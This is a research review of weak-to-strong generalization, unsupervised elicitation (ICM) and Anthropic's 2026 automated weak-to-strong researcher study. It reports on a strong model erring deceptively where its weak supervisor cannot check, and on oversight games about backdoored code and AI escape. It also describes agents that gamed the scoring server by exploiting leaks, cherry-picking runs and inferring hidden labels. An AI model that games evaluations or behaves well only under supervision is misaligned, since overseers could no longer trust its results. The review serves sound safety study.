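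All of these experiments assume that if training brings out the student's knowledge, the student will use it for the supervisor's purpose. Wenkai Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) questioned that assumption in *Super(ficial)-alignment*. (Wenkai Yang is not the Yang of the mathematical-reasoning experiments.) They were concerned that a strong model might behave well where its supervisor could check and badly elsewhere, in which case the training would look successful to the supervisor.

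One study examined training with two conflicting goals. The weak model taught the strong one to prefer harmless replies, while a second training signal rewarded something else. In the more realistic version, the second signal rewarded helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. The strong models ranged from GPT-2 models to Llama 3 70B, and the tests covered reward modelling and direct training on preferences.

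Some loss of harmlessness was to be expected, so the researchers looked at where it occurred. They counted a model as knowing an answer if its confidence in the correct answer was above 0.75. Their *deception score* is

$$\text{DS} = \frac{\text{new mistakes where the student knows the answer and the supervisor does not}}{\text{all new mistakes caused by the second goal}}$$

If the second goal causes 200 new mistakes and 60 of them are of this kind, the score is 0.3. Yang and colleagues found such mistakes in almost every experiment, and their share grew as the gap between the models widened. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model reduced the problem somewhat.

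"Deception" is a strong word for this result, because the researchers built the conflict into the training and nothing in the design shows that a student tracked what its supervisor knew. A simpler explanation is that a confident weak label pulls the student back towards the right answer and an unsure one does not, so a competing goal will cause most of its errors where the supervisor is unsure. The score also does not adjust for the number of questions that only the student knows. That number increases as the student becomes more capable than its supervisor, which may explain some of the upward trend.

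The practical danger does not depend on whether the model intends to deceive. Developers routinely train assistants for several goals at once, and the harm would occur where supervisors are least able to see it. Burns and colleagues had left this case open by assuming that base models would not deceive.

### The size of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. They did not train any students. Instead, they had existing language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary, and gave each model a separate rating for each role. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

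$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_{\text{adversary}}-E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its adversary wins one game in eleven. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that a model's skill at a game rises linearly with its general ability, between the level it needs to play at all and the level at which it can't improve further.

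| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | Both improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both improved, adversaries faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | Overseers improved, adversaries barely changed | 9.4% |

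The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The success rates already account for nested oversight, a form of bootstrapping that proceeds in steps. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and three steps with an 80% chance each have a 51% chance overall. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps were worthwhile in games where overseers improved faster than adversaries, but a single step was usually best where the adversary had the advantage at equal ability.

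These percentages are not forecasts, because the games are simple, the adversaries were only following a prompt, and the estimates extend trends among existing models and assume that each step is independent of the others. In the coding game, stronger adversaries won more often because they wrote more flaws that worked, not because they hid them better. The results bear only indirectly on weak-to-strong training, since an ordinary student is not trying to defeat its supervisor. They do show that the effect of a gap depends heavily on the task, as it did in the founding experiments.

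### Limits of the methods and of the agenda

A method can fail even when weak supervision contains enough information to find the correct answers. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) used a more general version of the earlier theory to analyze the methods separately from the information in the weak supervision. They proved that neither naive training nor refinement reaches the correct answers, even with unlimited data. Refinement falls short because the strong model remains partly uncertain about which concept the weak examples illustrate, so some of its new answers follow the wrong one.

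Under the same theory's assumptions, the failure lies in the simple methods, because another procedure succeeds. It identifies all the concepts in the strong model's answers, finds the one that best matches the weak answers and combines it with the strong model's own ability. In a small test, Somerstep and colleagues sorted answers from GPT-4o mini into groups and trained the model on the group closest to the weak answers. The model learned the desired persona without becoming less accurate. The test assumed that the model was a mixture of only two personas, and the researchers warned that the procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematics.

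None of the other studies showed that the agenda was unpromising either. Naive fine-tuning did badly in several of them, and the confidence loss and bootstrapping were unreliable, but most of the groups found a partial remedy. The agenda, as Arb Research described it in 2025, also includes tracking whether the techniques fail as models become more capable, and Arb counted the studies by Goel and Engels among the field's results.

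The possibility of an uncooperative student is the hardest objection to answer with better training on weak labels. If an honest model and a deceptive one behave identically wherever the supervisor can judge, the supervisor's labels cannot distinguish them, so another safeguard is needed. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how much combining safeguards can be expected to help. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided. From a theoretical analysis of seven alignment techniques, including weak-to-strong generalization, they tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes. They considered weak-to-strong generalization largely compatible with RLHF and with methods that intervene on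 a model's internal activity. However, adding it to RLHF would give little extra protection against sources of error that affect both, such as a human preference for answers that merely sound true.

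## 2024 to early 2026: former team members at Anthropic and training without outside labels

Human labels may favor answers that merely sound true. One response is to train without them, which researchers at Anthropic tried in 2025. Two of them, Burns and Leike, had co-written the founding paper on weak-to-strong generalization.

### The question at Anthropic

Leike said he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission", as Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*. But weak-to-strong generalization is a fairly small part of Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from 2025. The company's alignment researchers put it under scalable oversight, describing it as the option of leaving an imperfect training signal as it is and hoping the model generalizes well. They suggested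 three projects: building test sets with supervisors of varying quality, comparing tasks that are common in pretraining data with tasks that are new to the model, and supervising the steps of a model's work as well as its final answer.

Another suggestion on the list is closely related to the problem of imitation saliency. Researchers would add systematic errors to a correct training signal and make sure the model understands them, for example by explaining them in its prompt. They would then test whether any method stops the model from exploiting the errors.

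Anthropic cautioned that its own team was not necessarily working on the listed projects, so the list is weak evidence of the company's priorities. Anthropic mentioned that unsupervised methods might improve weak-to-strong generalization, for instance by making the student's answers consistent with one another. A few months later, Anthropic researchers published a method that removes the weak supervisor.

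### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) called the method Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM is a form of *unsupervised elicitation*, which draws out a model's abilities using only the model's own judgments. Hase, who had led the work on easy-to-hard generalization, was also a co-author.

Burns had worked on this idea before the Superalignment team existed. In 2022, he and three colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's internal activations along which a statement and its negation get confident and opposite answers. CCS needs no labels, but features other than truth also fit this pattern, and CCS often finds one of them instead. Wen and colleagues wanted a stricter test of whether a set of answers is coherent.

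ICM starts with a base model and a collection of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It looks for a set of true-or-false labels with two properties. The labels should be *mutually predictable*, meaning that the model can guess any one of them after seeing all the others. They should also be logically consistent. The score for a labelled set $D$ is

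$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D), \qquad \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of claim $x_i$, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the base model gives that label when its prompt contains all the other labelled claims. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ is the number of contradictions, and the weight $\alpha$ normally starts at 50. Under the consistency rules, two solutions to a problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, and A can't be better than B if B is better than A.

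A small example uses two school problems, each with two proposed answers. The first is how many apples are in 3 bags of 4, with proposed answers of 7 and 12. The second is how many pages someone reads in 6 days at 5 pages a day, with proposed answers of 11 and 30. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each applies to all four labels in the set.

| Labels for 7, 12, 11 and 30 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
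|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.91 | −18.9 | 4 | −22.9 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. Labelling everything "true" is the most predictable option, because a model that has seen only "true" labels predicts another "true", but the contradictions lower its score. The set "true, false, true, false" also follows a rule, since it marks as true the answers someone would get by adding instead of multiplying. The model in the example predicts those labels less well than the correct ones. ICM doesn't use the correct answers, so the correct labels score highest only if the model predicts them better than labels that follow any other consistent rule.

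With thousands of claims, there are far too many possible sets to score them all. ICM therefore searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, often eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, favouring unlabelled ones with a logical link to those already labelled. It can also return to a labelled claim and correct an earlier mistake.
3. It gives the claim whichever label the model finds more likely in light of the others.
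4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for the two claims and adopts the best if that raises the score.
5. It keeps the result if the total score has gone up. If the score has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, it keeps the result with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on.

Accepting some changes that lower the score early on helps the search escape from a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 1% chance after 2,560 steps. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy on one task fell only moderately. After the search, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

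### Results without labels

Wen and colleagues used three main tasks: judging solutions to GSM8K word problems, judging answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, and choosing the better of two assistant replies from the Alpaca dataset. In a fourth task, the model read two blog posts and guessed which one a man had written. The researchers chose this task because base models are much better at it than people, not because they wanted to improve the skill.

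| Task | Llama 3.1 model | Untrained | CCS | ICM | Labels from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 8B | about 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 70B | about 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) |
| Alpaca | 70B | about 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |
| Author's gender | 70B | about 65% | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) closed about 96% of the performance gap between the untrained model and the model given correct labels. Because ICM has no weak supervisor to use as a baseline, this figure is closer to Hase's "supervision gap recovered" (SGR) than to "performance gap recovered" (PGR).

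In the Alpaca experiment, one person labelled each training pair, while the majority view of four people set the correct answer for each test pair. The result therefore shows only that ICM predicted the majority's preference better than a model trained on individual opinions did. An answer that reflected a bias shared by most labellers would still count as correct.

The gender task comes closest to weak-to-strong supervision by people. Five annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs, and on 53.8% of the 48 pairs they labelled as examples for the model. Prompting the model with those examples did not bring out what it could do. But 48 labels little better than chance are very weak supervision, and the researchers did not try the confidence loss or the other remedies from the founding paper.

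Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels to which they had added random errors at the same rate, and ICM's labels worked better. This seems at odds with the founding experiments, in which students filtered out random errors but learned predictable ones. A likely explanation is that ICM's mistakes are ones the model would make anyway, so learning them does little harm. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study of different groups' values. ICM's labels were individually less accurate than the reference labels, but models trained on them did as well or better.

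At first, the researchers thought the results were "clearly too good to be true". They repeated the experiments on other datasets, ran the algorithm on files with the labels removed, and had a co-author replicate the findings with separate code.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. The model had to judge which of two poems was better according to someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, without being told about this preference. ICM did no better than guessing. They concluded that the method can only elicit concepts that are *salient* to the model, meaning those it already connects with the task. In a summary for Anthropic's blog, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, they added that people would still have to supply a task description or a constitution (a written set of principles), because ICM gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

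Ordinary moral judgments seem to be salient enough for ICM to elicit. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), applied ICM to four open base models and reached at least 81% accuracy on everyday questions of right and wrong, about as good as fine-tuning on human labels. Judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant was harder, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose only from 52% to 60%. The reference answers came from crowdworkers, so these experiments measure agreement with common opinion and can't show whether ICM would find a moral truth that most people miss.

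### An assistant trained without preference labels

The most ambitious experiment used ICM in place of human preferences to train an assistant. Wen and colleagues took nearly 400,000 pairs of replies from the data behind Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, and ignored the human labels. They used ICM to label 6,000 pairs, trained a reward model on those to label the rest, and then trained a second reward model on the whole set. The second model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

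The researchers then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the human-supervised one. The reward model Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these comparisons, so the result is not direct evidence of what users would prefer. Both assistants were also far less developed than the public version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data and won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

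Even so, a reward model trained without any human labels outperformed one trained on good human labels, in the setting where the field's first experiments had produced their weakest results.

The version of January 2026 is less favourable. Wen and colleagues rebuilt the assistant on the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. It was now only equal to its human-supervised counterpart on average, and worse at mathematics and code. They also trained reward models on smaller samples:

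| RewardBench accuracy with ICM | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 512 unlabelled pairs | 63% | 74% |
| 5,000 unlabelled pairs | 69% | 79% |

ICM with 5,000 pairs easily beat training on 512 human labels for both models. Against 5,000 human labels, ICM was slightly ahead on Haiku but behind on Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the test, nearly all the reward models scored close to chance, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so good labels had evidently taught it something it could not get from its own judgments.

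Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform human supervision once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks in question. They may be right, since people could judge most of these replies well, and human labels should be most useful in such cases. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the more capable one gained more from human labels, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for ICM.

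The revision also added a variant of the algorithm for long examples. The original has to fit many labelled examples into one prompt, which is impossible when each example is long. The new variant splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. It then resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident label and repeats the process.

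### Simpler methods with similar results

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) tested which parts of ICM were responsible for its success. Fabien Roger of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so some of the scrutiny came from inside the company.

One of their methods puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. The labels contain no information about which answers are right, but the examples show the model what the task looks like. Another method is a kind of bootstrapping with one model, which labels a batch of claims that then become the examples in its prompt for the next batch. The researchers combined this with the same logical rules as ICM. The table shows the share of the gap between the untrained model and correct labels that each method closed across the three main tasks.

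| Method | Prompting | Repeated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with logical consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within one percentage point of accuracy with correctly labelled examples. The ability was evidently so easy to elicit that the task was of little use for comparing methods. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels, while it reached about 68% with correct ones. None of the simple methods explicitly used mutual predictability, the part of ICM that Wen and colleagues had considered most important, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly.

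These results came from training sets of about 2,000 examples. Training on about 30,000 examples with correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing from the extra examples, and some collapsed to nearly random answers. Shrivastava and colleagues thought the model was learning something new in the larger training runs, which by definition cannot happen through elicitation. They did not test ICM itself at that size.

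They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA experiment. ICM's logical rule was built from the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to share a label if both were true or both were false. One question asks for the biggest European city that is not the seat of a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so they must share a label under the rule. A model that correctly labels Rome as false then labels the other three correctly without any knowledge of them. The checks by Wen and colleagues had ruled out training on the labels directly, but not this leak. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA therefore probably overstates what ICM can do without outside information.

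The other results were difficult to reproduce. With the published code and settings, ICM's labels on Alpaca reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished labelling 256 examples. A user with no correct answers to check against would not know to stop at 75%. On the gender task, accuracy peaked at about 65%, then fell to 60%. Other researchers told the group they had had similar problems. ICM was also slow, because checking one label means recalculating the probability of every other label in the set. Labelling 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B took hours on four high-end GPUs, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

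If anything, these results strengthen the broader finding that base models can do much better on these tasks than their untrained answers suggest, since very crude methods also work. But they weaken the case for ICM in particular and suggest that the benchmarks were too easy. As Shrivastava and colleagues pointed out, success on the benchmarks gives little reason to expect superhuman knowledge from a more powerful model, because real applications may involve human beliefs that are consistent, salient and wrong.

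### Three harder conditions

Several of the same researchers then built harder tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued that the usual benchmarks have three convenient properties: truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. Their tests removed each property in turn.

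The researchers tested prompting methods and linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM, which was too expensive. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which they trained a probe on simple number comparisons and then applied it to the real task. For the unsupervised probes, they used the correct answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true", so those scores may overstate the probes' performance.

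The model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem after the researchers altered one of them, chosen at random. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with the altered solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Accuracy fell further when the distracting feature was more salient to the model.

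Distractions that occurred naturally in the data caused more trouble. When the prompt asked whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. When it asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods gave labels that matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness. A clear description of the task was therefore not enough to specify it.

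**Imbalanced data.** Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. The researchers tested this situation on sequences of computer commands, measuring how often a method rated a safe sequence above a malicious one (guessing gives 0.5). When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which never sees those examples, reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. On GSM8K, two kinds of unsupervised probe did clearly worse than usual when every training solution was right but, to the researchers' surprise, about as well as usual when every one was wrong.

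**Impossible questions.** The last dataset mixed mathematics with political value judgments that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but every method was roughly equally confident about both. According to a shorter account on Anthropic's blog, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

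Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was *ensembling*, which combines up to 256 different probes in the hope that some detect truth. The other was to train a probe on both the unlabelled hard questions and easy questions with correct labels. The unlabelled questions should reveal which concepts are prominent in the model, and the easy labels should exclude the irrelevant ones. Both remedies helped in some cases, but neither was reliable across the three challenges. For example, one kind of ensemble was the only method to put factual accuracy ahead of political leaning, but it did not separate explicitness from toxicity.

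The most serious problem is that people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against, so a probe that had learned political leaning instead of truth could go unnoticed until it caused harm. The founding paper had left the same problem unsolved for weak-to-strong generalization. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods or any form of fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether even poor human labels would have pointed the model towards the right concept.

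### Removing the weak supervisor

Wen and colleagues described unsupervised elicitation as a "special case" of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision. There is a good case for seeing it as a continuation of that research, because both approaches rely on elicitation and Burns and colleagues had asked for methods based on the consistency of a student's answers. For the largest students, their confidence loss already gave most of the weight to the student's own answers. ICM takes this further by giving the supervisor no weight, though it also checks the student's answers against one another.

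Removing the supervisor might also help with imitation saliency, because a student can't copy errors from labels it never sees. The protection is incomplete, since a base model learns from human writing, and common human errors may be among the most salient patterns it learns. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of ICM, debate and bootstrapping, makes the related point that the search for coherent answers is unsupervised but the training pipeline as a whole is semi-supervised.

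The case against counting ICM as weak-to-strong generalization research is that the field studied what a model learns from flawed human judgments. ICM doesn't show which human errors a student copies, how the gap between supervisor and student affects the result, or when training should stop. It also discards information that only people have. A model would learn far more about which poems to prefer from a few hundred labels by the person who loves the sun, even careless ones, than from any amount of coherence. Alignment depends on what people want as well as on what is true, and the model's own judgments may not contain that information.

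On balance, ICM continues work on the wider problem of weak-to-strong supervision, but uses a different method from weak-to-strong generalization. The follow-up studies suggest that it went too far by dropping outside labels. When the most salient concept is the wrong one, a method needs some outside signal. Weak labels are an obvious candidate, alongside the easy questions Canavan and colleagues tried.

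In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike admitted that his team had made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear-cut answers, even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of the year. But he listed weak-to-strong generalization and unsupervised elicitation among the areas where researchers can measure progress, using the PGR. He thought such areas would suit automated researchers even if other parts of alignment did not. Anthropic tested that idea later in 2026 by having AI agents run experiments that again used a weak teacher.

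## 2026: AI agents take over the weak-to-strong experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods with little human help. It was a small trial of the automated alignment researcher that the Superalignment team had set out in 2023 to build. The study's five authors included Leike and Kirchner, both former members of that team, and Jiaxin Wen, who had led the work on ICM.

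Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose this problem for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* because an agent can use the PGR to tell by itself whether an idea worked. If agents could take over problems with a clear score, people would have more time for vaguer ones.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, open models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The student was far more capable than the supervisor, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. The researchers prepared three tasks, each with one test on familiar data and another on unfamiliar data.

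| Task | Training and familiar test data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two chat replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judge whether an answer to a maths problem is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competition problems, 2024 and 2025 |
| Judge whether a program is right | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

The chat task is a form of reward modelling, the setting where Burns and colleagues got their worst results. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on it: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, a version of unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help its supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23.

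Nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, then took over. Each had an isolated workspace, tools for training models and the code for the human baselines. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could download each other's code. The researchers had removed all correct labels from the workspaces, so an agent tested an idea by sending the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

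After five days and 800 agent-hours in total, the best PGR was 0.97. The whole search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

### One discovered method step by step

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), an established statistical procedure for data with hidden values. Here the hidden values are the true labels, that is, which reply is really better. The method alternates between estimating these labels and estimating how often the supervisor gets them wrong.

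1. It asks the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Three wordings and two orders give six opinions. Their average is the strong model's initial view, and their spread indicates how reliable that view is.
2. It describes each pair of replies by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average opinion, the spread of its opinions, and whether the two models agree.
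3. It fits a model of the supervisor's mistakes, which estimates from these features how likely the supervisor is to choose reply A when A is better, and when B is better. This step needs no correct labels, because it looks for the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
4. It combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's view, using Bayes' rule.
5. It fine-tunes the student on the resulting labels. The student's predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's mistakes and the labels. The method does this twice.

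The fourth step decides when to overrule the supervisor. If $\pi$ is the probability the strong model gives to "A is better" and the supervisor has chosen B, the new probability is

$$P(\text{A better}\mid \text{B chosen}) = \frac{\pi\,P(\text{B chosen}\mid \text{A better})}{\pi\,P(\text{B chosen}\mid \text{A better}) + (1-\pi)\,P(\text{B chosen}\mid \text{B better})}$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 0.7, and on pairs like this one the supervisor chooses B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. If the supervisor chose B, the probability that A is better is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or about 0.61, so the label changes to A. If the supervisor were much more reliable on such pairs, with rates of 90% and 10%, that probability would be about 0.21 and the label would stay B.

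The founding paper's confidence loss also combines the student's prediction with the supervisor's label, but it gives the student's prediction the same weight on every question. EM Posterior estimates how much to trust the supervisor's label for each question. It can still go wrong if both models share a bias, because the calculation would then contain no evidence that the label is wrong.

The best of the five methods that Wen and colleagues explained in detail reached 0.93. It used contrast-consistent search, a technique Burns had helped invent in 2022, to decide which weak labels to trust. Another method, Overlap Density, reached 0.75. It kept the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's own representation of the data, for example because similar examples had the same label. The researchers called this idea "alien", but it is close to the 2024 theory that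 a student can correct mislabelled examples through their correctly labelled neighbours.

One of the simplest methods was to train the student on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on the full set at half the learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, almost three times the human score of 0.23, so the human score was probably not very hard to beat.

### Different starting directions

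The researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, which they deliberately kept short and vague so that the agent had to work out the details. One direction was "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 454*). Others suggested using interpretability tools or changing the weights of the training examples.

For comparison, nine more agents started without assigned directions. They improved more slowly and ended lower, although Anthropic reported that they still reached almost three times the human baseline. Without directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues called this *entropy collapse*. They sorted the ideas into eleven families and measured the variety at each point by the Shannon entropy,

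$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. Nine agents on nine different families would give 3.2 bits. If six worked on self-training and three on ensembles, the figure would be 0.9.

Trying different directions helps because nine agents that all try the same thing learn little more than one would. The agents also share their findings, so a success in one direction can help the others. The researchers had expected some of the successful directions to fail.

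More detailed guidance made the results worse in development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale. Agents with a fixed workflow went straight from a plan to a full experiment, while agents without one ran a small test of the main assumption first. A list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked badly. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice, and the agents had to spend time on them.

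Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called setting the directions "the only meaningful role a human played in this research", but people also chose the models, built the datasets and decided what would count as success.

### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers next applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They allowed new settings for each task but no changes to the methods.

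| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | – | 0.75 | below 0 |

The best method transferred well to mathematics, and its PGR on code was still twice that of the human baseline. The second method made the student worse than its supervisor on code. This method relied heavily on what the strong model could do without training, and Qwen3-4B-Base was much weaker at judging code than mathematics.

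Both tests used the same pair of small models. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which replies people found helpful, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the range of random variation.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tested on a production model. In its summary, Anthropic called it the agents' "most effective method". In the full report, Wen and colleagues identified it as EM Posterior, "one of" the top-performing ideas. The full report is more specific and probably right. EM Posterior scored 0.78, well below the best, so the winning method's performance on a production model remains unknown. The Decoder's claim that "the results vanished in production", in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, is therefore a little too strong.

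The failure on Sonnet 4 came from the method's first step, where the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had asked the question badly, since the model had to answer "A" or "B" immediately, without reasoning first. That may explain this failure, but they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on. A method for supervising superhuman models would have to work on a new model at the first attempt, or at least without anyone being able to check whether it had worked.

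### Unlimited scoring

The agents never saw the correct labels for the chat task, but they could ask for a score as often as they liked. Each score depended on those labels and so revealed a little about them. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that this turned their test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

The agents had help from correct answers throughout, whereas Burns and colleagues had used correct answers mainly to measure results, apart from a few experiments such as ideal early stopping. Nobody could run the same search on a task that people cannot evaluate. The realistic use would be to find a method on tasks with known answers and then apply it to tasks without them, so the transfer results matter more than the 0.97.

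Agents also tried to game the scoring. Some relied on accidental patterns in the data that gave away the answers, some kept the luckiest of many training runs, and some used the scoring server to work out correct answers. On code, agents found ways to check the programs without using the supervisor or the student. Anthropic said it detected and disqualified these entries.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they fixed one, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Testing on unfamiliar data was not a reliable defence either, since some of the accidental patterns in the mathematics and code data also held in the harder test sets. The researchers used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to game than the other two.

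Only the detected entries were disqualified, so any that were missed could still distort the result. The success on mathematics is some reassurance, because a method that merely exploited quirks of the chat test would probably not have recovered 94% of the gap on another task.

### The human baseline and open-ended research

The comparison favored the agents, which had far more working time than the two researchers, could pursue any idea and began with the researchers' code. A post on LessWrong, *takes on automating alignment*, argued that people could have outperformed the agents if they had run the same number of experiments. That is plausible, but running so many experiments would have taken people far longer and cost much more than $22 an hour. The study is stronger evidence that agents lower the cost of this kind of search than that they have better ideas than people.

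Critics say that models lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth trying. Anthropic suggested that enough cheap attempts might make up for this. If so, the difficult part of alignment research would be evaluating results properly.

This works only where there is a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

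The agents did all the engineering without help and started in directions close to the authors' own. They then dismissed promising hypotheses based on tests with small, hand-made datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also left more than half their budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

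Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, so their result applies to the agents of mid-2026 and may not hold for later ones. The result is consistent with the April study, which they classed among tasks with an automatic score, because models can be very good at improving a given metric before they are good at choosing one.

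Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments" even if no agent tried to sabotage it. Much of alignment research consists of vaguely defined tasks that people supervise badly, so mistakes could go unnoticed in the case for releasing a model.

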